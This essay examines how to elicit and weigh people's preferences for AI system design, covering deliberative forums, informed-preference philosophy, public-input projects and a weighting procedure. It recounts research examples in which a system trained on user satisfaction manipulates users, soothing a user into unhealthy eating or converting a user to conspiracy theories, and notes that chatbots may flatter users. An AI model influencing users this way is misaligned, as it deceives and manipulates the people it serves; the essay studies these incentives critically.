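Among people who discussed policy with a chatbot, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the AI proposals, counting movement in either direction. Much of this could be noise. If nobody changed their mind, but each answer was equally likely to be a point too low, exactly right or a point too high, two surveys would still differ by 0.89 points on average. The policy conversations did shift opinions significantly more than the travel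 conversations, so there was a real effect, but it was smaller than the average movement in ratings.

Proposals that gained support in the Deliberative Polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The correlation was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the AI proposals (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues note that noise in both sets of results probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is. They found no significant correlation among people who talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a correlation would have been harder to detect.

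Hewitt and colleagues take the agreement as preliminary evidence that the models influence people in a desirable way. But the agreement doesn't show that the chatbots gave balanced information. If people move half a point in favour of a proposal after hearing both sides, a chatbot that gives only the case in favour will probably move its users in the same direction, and perhaps further. A chatbot could present only one side of every proposal and still agree perfectly with the Deliberative Polls.

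A correlation also doesn't detect a constant shift in one direction. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1, and a chatbot changes it by 0, +1 and +2. The correlation is perfect, even though the chatbot's effect is one point more favorable on every proposal. Such a shift would be a particular concern on the AI proposals, where a chatbot's maker may benefit from the answers. Hewitt and colleagues told the models to keep their names secret but gave them almost no other instructions, so the models didn't have to present both sides.

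The spread of opinion did differ between the two settings. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 in the Deliberative Polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this. The rise in spread after the chatbot conversations was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so discussing the topic may not have caused it.

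The two comparisons suggest that some of the opinion change in a Deliberative Poll doesn't require discussion with other citizens, as Goodin and Niemeyer would expect, but that narrowing the gap between parties may require it. This is only a guess, because the settings differed in many other ways, including that one lasted ten minutes and the other a whole weekend.

A better test of balance would examine what the chatbots wrote. People who disagree about a proposal could check the transcripts for missing or distorted arguments, as advisory committees do with briefing material. Researchers could also ask people about their values beforehand and see whether the conversation brought their policy opinions closer to those values. Sniderman and Theriault found this effect when people heard both sides.

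### What remained after a year

The voters who met in Dallas and the control group answered further surveys in July 2020, in the weeks before that year's presidential election, and just after it. Fishkin and colleagues combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

Over the weekend, participants' average scores moved significantly on all five subjects, to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four. By July, ten months later, their overall scores had moved considerably back towards where they started. The remaining difference was still significant, but it appeared to vanish once Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for changes in the control group over the same period. A lasting change on one or two of the 26 proposals could be missed in the overall average.

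The surveys around the election didn't repeat the policy questions, so the study provides no evidence that any change in opinion on a policy lasted a full year. Its ten-month results suggest that most of the change didn't last that long.

After a year, participants and the control group did differ in how they intended to vote. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues also report significant differences in actual voting behaviour. During 2020, participants followed the campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not learned this by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it afterwards. Fishkin and colleagues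 call this pattern a civic awakening and think it explains the difference in votes.

The weekend probably doesn't account for all of the 24-point difference between the two leads. Fishkin and colleagues show that dropout barely changed how the groups compared, but the groups could still have differed politically at the start. Their better check uses the control group to predict participants' votes from their characteristics and opinions before the event. The predictions were close for most participants. The main exceptions were people who had started near the centre or slightly to the left of it, who favoured Biden more than predicted.

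Fishkin and colleagues don't consider the return to earlier policy opinions a failure of public consultation, because a consultation needs people's judgement while the arguments are fresh. They expect memories to fade as people go back to their usual friends and news. These participants also went home to a bitter presidential campaign over many of the same issues. A similar campaign over whether a chatbot should keep past conversations is unlikely, so opinions formed at a forum on AI might face less pressure to revert, but people might also forget the arguments sooner with nothing to remind them.

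## Which preferences have authority when they change

The voters who met in Dallas gave their opinions before the weekend, at the end of it and ten months later. Anyone basing policy on those opinions would have had to choose which set to use. Another survey wouldn't settle that choice, because surveys can show when people changed their minds but not which of their opinions ought to count.

Suppose a user of an AI assistant ranks privacy first, ahead of accuracy and safety. After a weekend forum with a balanced briefing, she ranks accuracy first, safety second and privacy third. She answers carefully both times, so the change isn't just the kind of noise that complicated the kidney study.

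Her two rankings may not conflict. If she learned at the forum that the company deletes stored conversations after a month, the options differ less in privacy than she had thought, and her weight on privacy should fall. A designer can then use the second ranking, because it fits the real options.

The case is harder if she had the right range in mind both times and would now give up less accuracy for the same privacy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates changes that come from learning or reasoning from those that come from drift, deliberate choice or personal transformation. Learning or reasoning gives the later preference some claim to be better informed, but after the other kinds of change neither preference has that claim. A forum could easily produce both sorts of change, since a participant may hear a good argument and also make friends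 with an enthusiastic engineer.

### Authority from consent

People have to live with the rules an AI system follows, which is a reason to go by what they actually think. Lafont (2017) makes this case for laws in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* She argues that citizens owe each other reasons that everyone can reasonably accept for the policies they force each other to obey. When they have such reasons, they can regard the laws as their own. Good policies must also be "endorsed by those who will be bound by them".

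Lafont criticises the proposal to let citizens' juries, Deliberative Polls and similar forums make binding decisions. Supporters claim that deliberation filters raw opinion into considered judgement and that random selection makes the group a mirror of the population. Lafont argues that supporters can defend binding forums with either claim but not with both.

If the forum's authority comes from the filter, it is hard to explain why its members should resemble the public. A group of experts might decide better, and so might a group that included some foreigners or left out people likely to be biased. It is also hard to explain why the public should vote in elections, where nothing filters their opinions.

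If the participants' authority comes from mirroring the public, the public should trust them because they are like everyone else. But the better deliberation filters their opinions, the less like everyone else they become. The Americans who turned against the secret use of past chats at the 2023 forum had spent a weekend on the subject, and hardly any other Americans had. Lafont opens her essay with a remark by James Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, that a sample speaking for the nation differs from the whole citizenry speaking for itself.

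Lafont wants the whole public to deliberate better, and she thinks forums can help. But she opposes letting a forum's conclusions bind people who may never have heard the reasons for them.

A supporter of binding forums could reply that people who haven't deliberated often have no settled view to respect. This is a good reason to distrust their first answers, but it doesn't show that they are bound by someone else's informed answers.

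How much this matters depends on the system. Lafont is concerned with laws, which people must obey. A chatbot user can often change a setting or switch to another product, but someone whose benefit claim is handled by a government AI system can do neither. Consent matters most for systems that people can't individually refuse.

If consent is what counts, our user's assistant should now rank privacy third, because she does. If she goes back to ranking it first after ten months, the assistant should too. But the forum gives the company no right to demote privacy for a user who also ranked it first but didn't attend. The company could show him the same briefing and ask him again.

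### Authority from information

People can want things that won't benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People can also fail to want things they would love, such as the taste of pineapple if they have never tried it. Philosophers who think that a person's good depends on her own attitudes therefore tend not to rely only on her actual attitudes.

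Full-information accounts of a person's good look to what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as intellectually, her situation and the ways her life might go (Norlin 1995, reviewing work by Connie Rosati). Part of their appeal is that they keep a link between a person's good and what moves her. Loeb (1995) notes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that without such a link, it is hard to say why she should take any interest in her own good.

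Richard Brandt tests each desire by asking whether it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton appeals instead to an adviser, who is the same person with full information. As Shemmer (2011) puts Railton's view in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it.

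The two versions can lead to different answers. If our user were fully informed, she would understand every privacy setting and might happily adjust them each week, so she would have little use for a cautious default. But she could still want her ordinary self to have one, knowing that she never opens the settings menu. A forum could put Railton's question to participants by asking how the assistant should behave for someone who hasn't heard the briefing. Their answers might differ from their own rankings and would be more relevant for most users.

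Shemmer restricts Railton's account by adding that my informed self can't reasonably want me to want something I have no rational way of coming to want. Her advice is therefore limited by what she could reliably convey to me, which brings the account closer to Lafont's. Forum participants' neighbours could come to endorse the result if the participants changed their minds for reasons they could explain in ten minutes, but probably not if the change depended on spending two days in a particular room.

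Fishkin makes a similar claim about whole populations. In a line Lafont quotes, he says Deliberative Polling has "a strong basis for representing the considered judgments of the people". The poll estimates what the public would think under good conditions, just as Railton's adviser represents what one person would want under ideal conditions.

### Whether a fully informed standpoint exists

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that such accounts are unworkable, mainly because one person may be unable to hold all the relevant knowledge at once. Suppose someone is choosing between life as a monk and life as a trader. To know fully what each life would be like for her, she may have to take on its attitudes, and a person who has come to love silence may no longer be able to feel the excitement of a trading floor. If she tries one life after the other, the first will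 affect how she experiences the second.

Rosati (1995) raises the same difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, arguing that we would have to compare the lives as the different people we would become in them. She cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defends the old view that comparing two people's satisfaction is no easier when both are possible versions of oneself. The monk may rate his life 9 out of 10 and the trader may rate hers 8, but nobody has shown that they are using the same scale.

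It is also unclear why anyone should listen to such an adviser. According to Norlin, one of Rosati's two objections starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Somebody who knew everything about every possible life might care about very different things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A person who values loyalty partly because she can't know how her friends will behave might value it less, or differently, if she knew everything.

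Most of this doesn't apply to a weekend forum. A participant can learn how long a company keeps conversations and how much accuracy it gains by keeping them without living two incompatible lives, and she can easily hold both facts in mind at once. She is also recognisably the same person afterwards, so she has no special reason to regard her new ranking as someone else's.

A narrower version of the objection still holds, because some relevant knowledge comes from experience. A participant whose medical records were leaked knows something about privacy that the briefing can't fully convey, and a participant whom an automated system rejected for a job knows something about explanation. The English citizens' juries heard from a kidney patient but not from a rejected job applicant. If two forums each gave people accurate facts and good arguments but called different witnesses, they could end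 with different rankings, and we couldn't use the idea of an informed preference to decide which ranking was the informed one.

Modest information can also move someone's ranking further from the one she would hold with full information. Suppose our user moves privacy from first to third after learning how much data storage improves accuracy. If she had also learned that hackers had twice broken into the company's servers, she would have put privacy first again. Her original ranking then matches her fully informed one, and the forum moved her away from it. Organisers could test for this by giving groups different briefings, written by people who disagree about what matters, and checking whether the groups' rankings agree.

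*Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's article, raises a further objection. Philosophers who idealise attitudes usually think that the informed response makes something valuable, so they can't give the obvious reason why information helps, which is that it lets people detect independent facts about value. The objection is weaker for a deliberative forum, because much of what participants learn concerns plain facts, such as who can read their conversations, and knowing these facts helps them pick the policy that does what they want. It is stronger when the facts are already clear and only the weight on privacy changes.

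On the informed-preference view, our user's assistant should put privacy third as long as the briefing left out nothing that would have changed her mind. If she goes back to her old ranking because she has forgotten the arguments, the assistant should still put privacy third, since forgetting them isn't a reason to rank privacy differently. Those who rely on consent would have the assistant use her old ranking again, so the two views disagree about her most clearly some months after the forum.

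### Authority from the process

Informed-preference accounts assume that there is a fact about what a person would want. If people construct their preferences while answering, there may be no definite fact to discover. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) applied this idea in *Valuing Environmental Resources* to surveys that ask how much people would pay for an environmental improvement. They argued that a main problem with these surveys is the unrealistic mental work they demand. A respondent has to turn everything she cares about in, say, a cleaner river into a single sum of money, usually for the first time.

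They proposed using the methods of decision analysis to break the problem into parts and help people build an answer. They said a survey designer should work like an architect, who builds something sound, rather than an archaeologist, who finds what was already there. The result then has authority because the process that produced it is defensible.

Our user made her first ranking in a few seconds, from the word "privacy" and whatever that brought to mind. On this view, that ranking was not yet a preference, so the forum did not overturn one. Her second ranking has more authority if the forum showed her real ranges, used a fair list of values, and let her check what her weights implied. If it did none of this, neither ranking has much authority, and the designer should start again.

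The process view differs from the informed-preference view when two careful processes disagree, as the Coventry and Manchester juries did about recruitment. On the informed-preference view, there is a fact about what informed people would want, so at least one jury was a poor guide to it. Gregory and colleagues could accept that two sound processes produced different results. That seems more realistic, but it gives a regulator no reason to choose one result over the other. It is probably sensible to report the disagreement as part of the findings and to avoid policies that only one of the results supports.

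The process view also fits some people badly. A journalist who has spent years protecting her sources formed her preference for privacy before she took the survey. If a structured interview leads her to move privacy from first to third, it may have weakened a view she had thought about for longer than the interviewer had. A fair process would need to find out early whether a participant already has reasons for her ranking, and what they are.

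Building a preference also carries a risk of abuse, because the person who builds it has a lot of influence over the result. Unlike someone measuring an existing preference, she has nothing to check the result against and can only point to the rules she followed, so other people have to be able to inspect those rules and object to them.

### Authority from agreed norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any of these preferences is the right target for an AI system. They argue that people derive preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is useful as information about those but has no special standing. In their view, a system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them.

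They point out that much of the training that companies describe as learning human preferences already works this way. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy more. Similarly, a dog show judge picks the better poodle regardless of which pet she would take home.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant as the standard for a general-purpose AI assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain what a person wants, or apply her preferences from one context to another without good reason. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her choose without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests, leaves her free to change them, and doesn't manipulate her. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

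An assistant built on this ideal would not treat either of our user's rankings as its goal. Some protections would hold whatever she ranked first. If people agree that no assistant should secretly use conversations, then hers must not, even though privacy now comes third for her. Within those limits, the assistant can learn something about her from the change in her ranking. It might ask whether she now wants it to remember more, and it should notice if she cares about her medical questions in a way that she doesn't care about her recipes.

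Unlike an average of weights, agreed norms can also give some people more say than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Copyright holders might still deserve a veto. They also suggest that the people most exposed to a harm might count for more in judgements about it, partly because they tend to know more about it. By the same reasoning, a user who depends on an assistant to hide her address from a violent ex-husband might have a stronger claim about privacy than someone who mildly dislikes adverts.

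But people also change their minds about norms, as they did about some of the rules proposed at the 2023 forum. A designer who wants to use the norms people agree on still has to decide whether to ask before or after the briefing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree on where no agreement exists. That makes negotiation much easier, but it again raises the question of how well informed the hypothetical negotiators are.

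Norms don't remove the need for weights either. Two people can agree that an assistant should be accurate and protect privacy, but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. A fixed rule, such as "never store medical questions without permission", settles some of these conflicts in advance, but it can't settle all of them.

Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that people can agree on a limited set of rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. They also distinguish the procedure a system uses from the standard that makes its behaviour right. A company could therefore keep using people's weights as evidence while accepting that satisfying them isn't the ultimate aim.

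### Judging by initial, current or final preferences

An assistant can change a user's mind itself, as well as respond when a forum has changed it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The designers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is entirely content, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

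In the usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, one fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Her state of mind at step $t$ is $\theta_t$, and the system's action can change it. If $R_\theta(a)$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to action $a$, there are three simple ways to score $H$ steps:

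$$\text{initial} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \qquad \text{current} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad \text{final} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

The first uses the preferences the person had at the start to judge everything. The second uses the preferences she has at each step to judge that step. The third uses the preferences she has at the end to judge everything that came before.

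In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. As he naturally is, Bob scores each step of doing nothing at 10 and each step of influence at −100. As a believer, he scores doing nothing at −100 and influence at 100. Over three steps, starting from his natural state, the totals are:

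| Whose judgement counts | Influence at every step | Do nothing at every step | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial Bob | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Do nothing |
| Current Bob, step by step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Influence |
| Final Bob | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Influence |

Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step rewards influence when the later gains outweigh the early objections. Over two steps, influencing Bob would score 0 and doing nothing 20, so the system would leave him alone. With a third step, influencing him scores higher than doing nothing. Shortening the horizon doesn't always prevent influence, though, because some influence brings immediate gains and does its damage later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust next month, so a system that looks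 only one step ahead will choose it.

Judging by final preferences is worse. The system would influence Bob even if it had only one step, because the converted Bob values that step at 100 and the original Bob's objection is ignored.

Judging by initial preferences looks safe in the table only because Bob doesn't start as a believer. If he did, the system would have to keep him one, and pull him back if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The rule can also reward changing someone. They adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would come to hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

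The totals for current and final Bob also assume that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. This is Rosati's problem of comparing possible selves. Suppose believers use bigger numbers for the same strength of feeling, so that the converted Bob's scores should count for half. Influence then totals 0 by current preferences, and doing nothing wins. By final preferences, influence still wins by 150 to 30, and would keep winning until the believer's points were worth a tenth of the original Bob's.

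Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems roughly follow these rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use people's current preferences. Chatbot training often resembles using their final preferences, because people rate an answer after it may have flattered or persuaded them.

### Attempts to avoid the choice

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. One rule uses the preferences a person would have had without the AI system, which a control group is meant to reveal. This avoids freezing the person's views, but it rules out helping to improve them beyond what would have happened anyway. A stricter rule forbids the system from altering the course of the person's preferences at all, and in most of their examples the system then does nothing. Another rule treats one state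 of mind as the correct one, as full-information accounts do. Someone then has to decide which state that is, and serving it can still change the person into somebody else, as it did the poet.

The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as doing nothing, which avoids adding one version's points to another's. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, since his natural self objects to any influence. Doing nothing passes because every policy is compared with it, even though the converted Bob would give it −300. The rule therefore favours the status quo, whatever it is.

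No formula based on the scores alone can resolve the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and a digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of them and wants them in future. Many people would approve of the nudges but object to the conspiracy theories. The cases differ in the kind of influence involved, which the mathematics doesn't represent.

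Our user's shift from privacy to accuracy could likewise have come from a balanced briefing or from a company's promotional video, and her two rankings would look the same in the data. A company that knows it will be judged by her final ranking can protect her conversations better or get her to care less about privacy. The second may well be cheaper, which is a good reason to keep a company that will benefit from the answers away from the briefing.

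Judging the system by her initial ranking, which put privacy first, removes this incentive but gives the system a reason to keep the briefing from her, since she might come out of it willing to share more. The cautious rule would let the company store more of her conversations only if both her earlier and later rankings favored that over the present arrangement. It would allow an improvement in accuracy that did not reduce her privacy.

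She might also have wanted to hear the arguments, whatever they did to her ranking. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express this directly, because people in it score actions, not changes from one state of mind to another. A survey can easily ask about it. Before the briefing, organisers could ask each participant whether she wants her later answer to replace the one she has just given, and who she would trust to write the material. If she says yes, those who rely on consent have a reason to accept her informed ranking even after she has forgotten the arguments for it. Her agreement would apply only to that briefing and to her own assistant.

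## Using stated weights in an AI specification

Few organisations have asked people for weights, built the system those weights imply and let people correct it. A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, came close. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters, food pantries and other organisations, and its dispatchers choose who gets each donation. The dispatchers handled over 100 donations on a busy day, and a fifth of the recipients were getting 70% of all donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly without making the drives much longer.

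In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing an algorithm to allocate donations with 23 staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations. Each participant first chose between two recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed on factors such as travel time (from 0 to over 60 minutes), local poverty rate (from 0 to 60%) and weeks since the last donation. A program estimated revealed weights from these choices.

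Participants could then write their own rule, which gave a recipient points for each level of each factor. These points are stated weights with a known range. Participants tried their rule on a few new choices and adjusted it. Later, 13 of them made another 50 to 100 choices to retrain the program.

Finally, the researchers showed each person both models as graphs without revealing which was which, and went through every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answer. Of the 15 people who reached this step, ten chose the model learned from their choices and five chose their own rule.

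Many of the ten had built the learned model last, so it matched their current thinking. Others found it more nuanced. Four of the five who kept their own rule said the rule was better at weighing what mattered and ignoring what didn't. On new choices, the learned models were right 83% of the time on average and the rules 78%. This test favours the learned models because it used the same kind of question they had learned from.

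### When choices and reasons conflict

Two participants resolved a conflict between their rule and their choices in opposite ways. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rule, although it predicted only 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. A member of the charity's staff had written a rule that favoured poor areas but tended to choose short drives. She chose the learned model because she decided travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

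Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems*, propose a way for software to handle such conflicts. They worked with a large survey on energy policy in which people made choices and explained them in writing. Suppose someone picks the cheapest plan but writes only about protecting the landscape. Her choice suggests that she cares about cost, and her reason suggests that she cares about the environment. The software estimates values from both and, when they conflict, gives priority to the written reason. It can also question people whose choices and reasons conflict, using a technique called active learning to pick the questions that should be most informative.

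Addressing the conflicts improved the estimates of people's values, but the method for choosing what to ask did not do substantially better than similar existing methods. The evidence therefore supports asking people about conflicts more strongly than it supports this way of choosing which ones to ask about.

Giving priority to reasons is also debatable. Liscio and colleagues assume that if a person chose by weighing her values, the reason she gives will reveal them. That assumption fits the shelter director, but the rule would have gone against the member of staff, who looked at both models and sided with her choices. A person may also think of an explanation afterwards because it sounds respectable. When someone's reasons and choices conflict, it seems better to show her the conflict and let her decide.

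### How much each person's answer counts

The charity's algorithm ranked the possible recipients using each participant's model, then combined the rankings by giving more points to higher places. The participants also decided how to divide the votes among the groups, on average giving 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member counted about five times as much as each person from a recipient organisation.

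This also affected the balance of values, because the staff put much more weight on travel time and the last donation than on need. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. Eliciting each person's weights carefully doesn't settle whose preferences should govern.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more food to poorer areas, while the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. This is only weak evidence that the weights were right, because dispatchers had tended to pick recipients they remembered from recent donations, and an algorithm that considered every recipient might have done better with many different weights.

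### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted many more people but asked much less of each. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 American adults read short statements about how an AI should behave and voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a chatbot to follow them.

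Before voting, participants received instructions and answers to common questions, but no balanced briefing or group discussion. They also didn't have to make trade-offs. The organisers' examples included statements that an AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should not say racist or sexist things. Most people could agree with both, but their votes wouldn't determine what a chatbot should do when a novelist asks it to write dialogue for a racist character.

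The selection rule made this problem worse. Software divided participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance of agreement in one group by the chance in the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The rule protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it also tends to discard statements about how to settle conflicts between values, because people often disagree most about those conflicts.

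Weights can also enter a list of principles without anyone choosing them, because repeating an idea gives it more influence in training. The word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's own list. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements from the public to avoid this. That is sensible, but treating every idea equally is also a weighting that no participant asked for.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to every one of five to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model that applied its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

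These participants saw concrete responses, which is better than voting for general principles. But OpenAI acknowledges that they judged the responses "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". Someone could approve of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI staff then drafted changes to the Model Spec and, after an internal review, adopted some and left out others. They did not check the final proposals with the participants, whereas the food charity's participants saw the models that would represent them.

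The same participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to score new responses. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time.

The researchers tried two versions of the score. One used all the criteria, about 15 for each prompt, weighted by people's ratings. The other used at most four popular, compatible criteria, weighted equally. The two versions agreed with the group's overall ranking on 75% and 76% of pairs. The ratings were still useful, because they had helped to select the short list. But once a designer has a good list of criteria, precise weights may add little, at least for responses like these.

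### What a designer gets from importance ratings

A chatbot's developer usually gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which take precedence over the user's requests. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 people to rate the importance of 13 values in these instructions from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 3.32 to 4.72, and six were above 4.

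Suppose a designer turned these averages into weights by dividing each by their total. Privacy, the highest-rated value, would get 9.2%, and the lowest-rated value would get 6.5%. If all thirteen values were weighted equally, each would get 7.7%, so using the ratings would hardly change the system. People's answers don't show whether the designer should first subtract 1, the lowest possible rating, from every average, which would change the two weights to 9.7% and 6.0%.

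The ranking of values also depended on the question. When people chose up to five values for particular kinds of instruction, freedom from bias came first on average and privacy third. Either ranking is useful for deciding which values the instructions should cover, and a designer who left out privacy would clearly be ignoring users. But neither shows how much accuracy people would give up for more privacy.

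Even the names of the values can be misleading, because people can mean different things by them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote for an AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. A designer couldn't tell from a high weight on truthfulness which of these to build.

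### A procedure for eliciting weights

A designer who needs weights for a real decision could combine the better parts of these projects with the methods in earlier sections:

1. Define each value and state its range. For an assistant, accuracy might run from 80% to 90% of factual questions, and privacy from keeping conversations for 100 days to not keeping them at all. People outside the company should check the list for missing values and for values that it splits into too many parts.
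2. Ask for swing weights, which respond to ranges much better than importance ratings do. Add at least one direct trade-off question as a check.
3. Show each person the system her weights produce, including cases where it does something she might not expect, and let her revise them.
4. Give a random half of the participants balanced information and time to discuss it. The other half gets nothing new at this stage.
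5. Ask everyone again, with the same ranges. The half without the briefing provides the retest baseline, and they can have their briefing afterwards.
6. Keep an interval instead of a single number. It should cover the answers from different methods and occasions, as well as the uncertainty from asking only a sample.
7. Set a date for renewal, and list the events that would bring it forward.

Events matter for renewal because AI systems can change faster than any survey schedule. Neumann and colleagues note that xAI changed the instructions for its Grok chatbot several times within a week in July 2025. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an evolving document" in *Our approach to the Model Spec* and has a process for changing parts of it as the company learns from use and feedback. A new model that changes the ranges should also trigger a review, even if the next scheduled one is a year away.

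### Whether the interval settles the choice

Unstable weights matter only if they change what the designer would do. Suppose two designs for the assistant have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Score | Conversations kept for | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design X | 90% | 1 | 70 days | 0.3 |
| Design Y | 84% | 0.4 | 0 days | 1 |

The scores assume that every percentage point and every day count equally. If $w$ is the weight on accuracy, privacy has a weight of $1-w$, and X is better when:

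$$w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.4w + (1-w)$$

This simplifies to $0.6w > 0.7(1-w)$, so X wins if $w$ is above 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

| Accuracy weight | Value of X | Value of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.615 | 0.730 |
| 0.54 | 0.678 | 0.676 |
| 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.640 |
| 0.65 | 0.755 | 0.610 |
| 0.70 | 0.790 | 0.580 |

If the interval for accuracy is 0.60 to 0.70, X wins at every weight in that range. Even if people gave different answers in March and September, the designer doesn't need to know which were right. If the interval is 0.45 to 0.65, Y wins at one end and X at the other, so the designer can't choose between them from the weights alone.

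An exchange rate makes the same test easier to understand. Choosing X over Y gains six points of accuracy and adds 70 days of storage, or about 12 days for each point. A weight between 0.60 and 0.70 means that people would accept 15 to 23 more days of storage for each point, so they should prefer X. A weight between 0.45 and 0.65 means 8 to 19 days, so they could prefer either design. The exchange rate is also better to write into a specification, because it remains valid if the ranges change.

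The scores need testing as well as the weights. If Y turned out to be 85% accurate and X had to keep conversations for 80 days, X would win only at weights above 0.62. The interval from 0.60 to 0.70 would no longer settle the choice, because it includes weights on both sides of 0.62.

An average can also hide disagreement. If 70 people give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and 30 give it 0.3, the average is 0.65, which favors X, but 30 people would be better off with Y. A larger sample would make the average more certain but would not remove the disagreement.

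When the interval doesn't settle the choice, the designer can ask people whether they would accept 70 days of storage for six more points of accuracy. She can also look for a compromise, such as a design halfway between the two, with 87% accuracy and 35 days of storage. For weights between 0.45 and 0.65, this design would score at most 0.07 below the better of X and Y, while X could score as much as 0.12 below and Y 0.15. The choice matters less near the crossover, where X and Y are almost equally good by people's own weights. Hitzig and colleagues likewise found that people's preferences were close to evenly split when two responses had similar scores.

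### One user's settings and rules for everyone

The designer may not have to choose between X and Y if each user can pick how long the assistant keeps her conversations. Even a quite unstable weight may do little harm if it governs only one person's settings, because she can change them when she sees the result. The assistant could show her the two designs and ask which she prefers, then ask again if she keeps changing the setting. It should probably not try to infer her weights from a few ratings, since personal information added little to predictions in PRISM.

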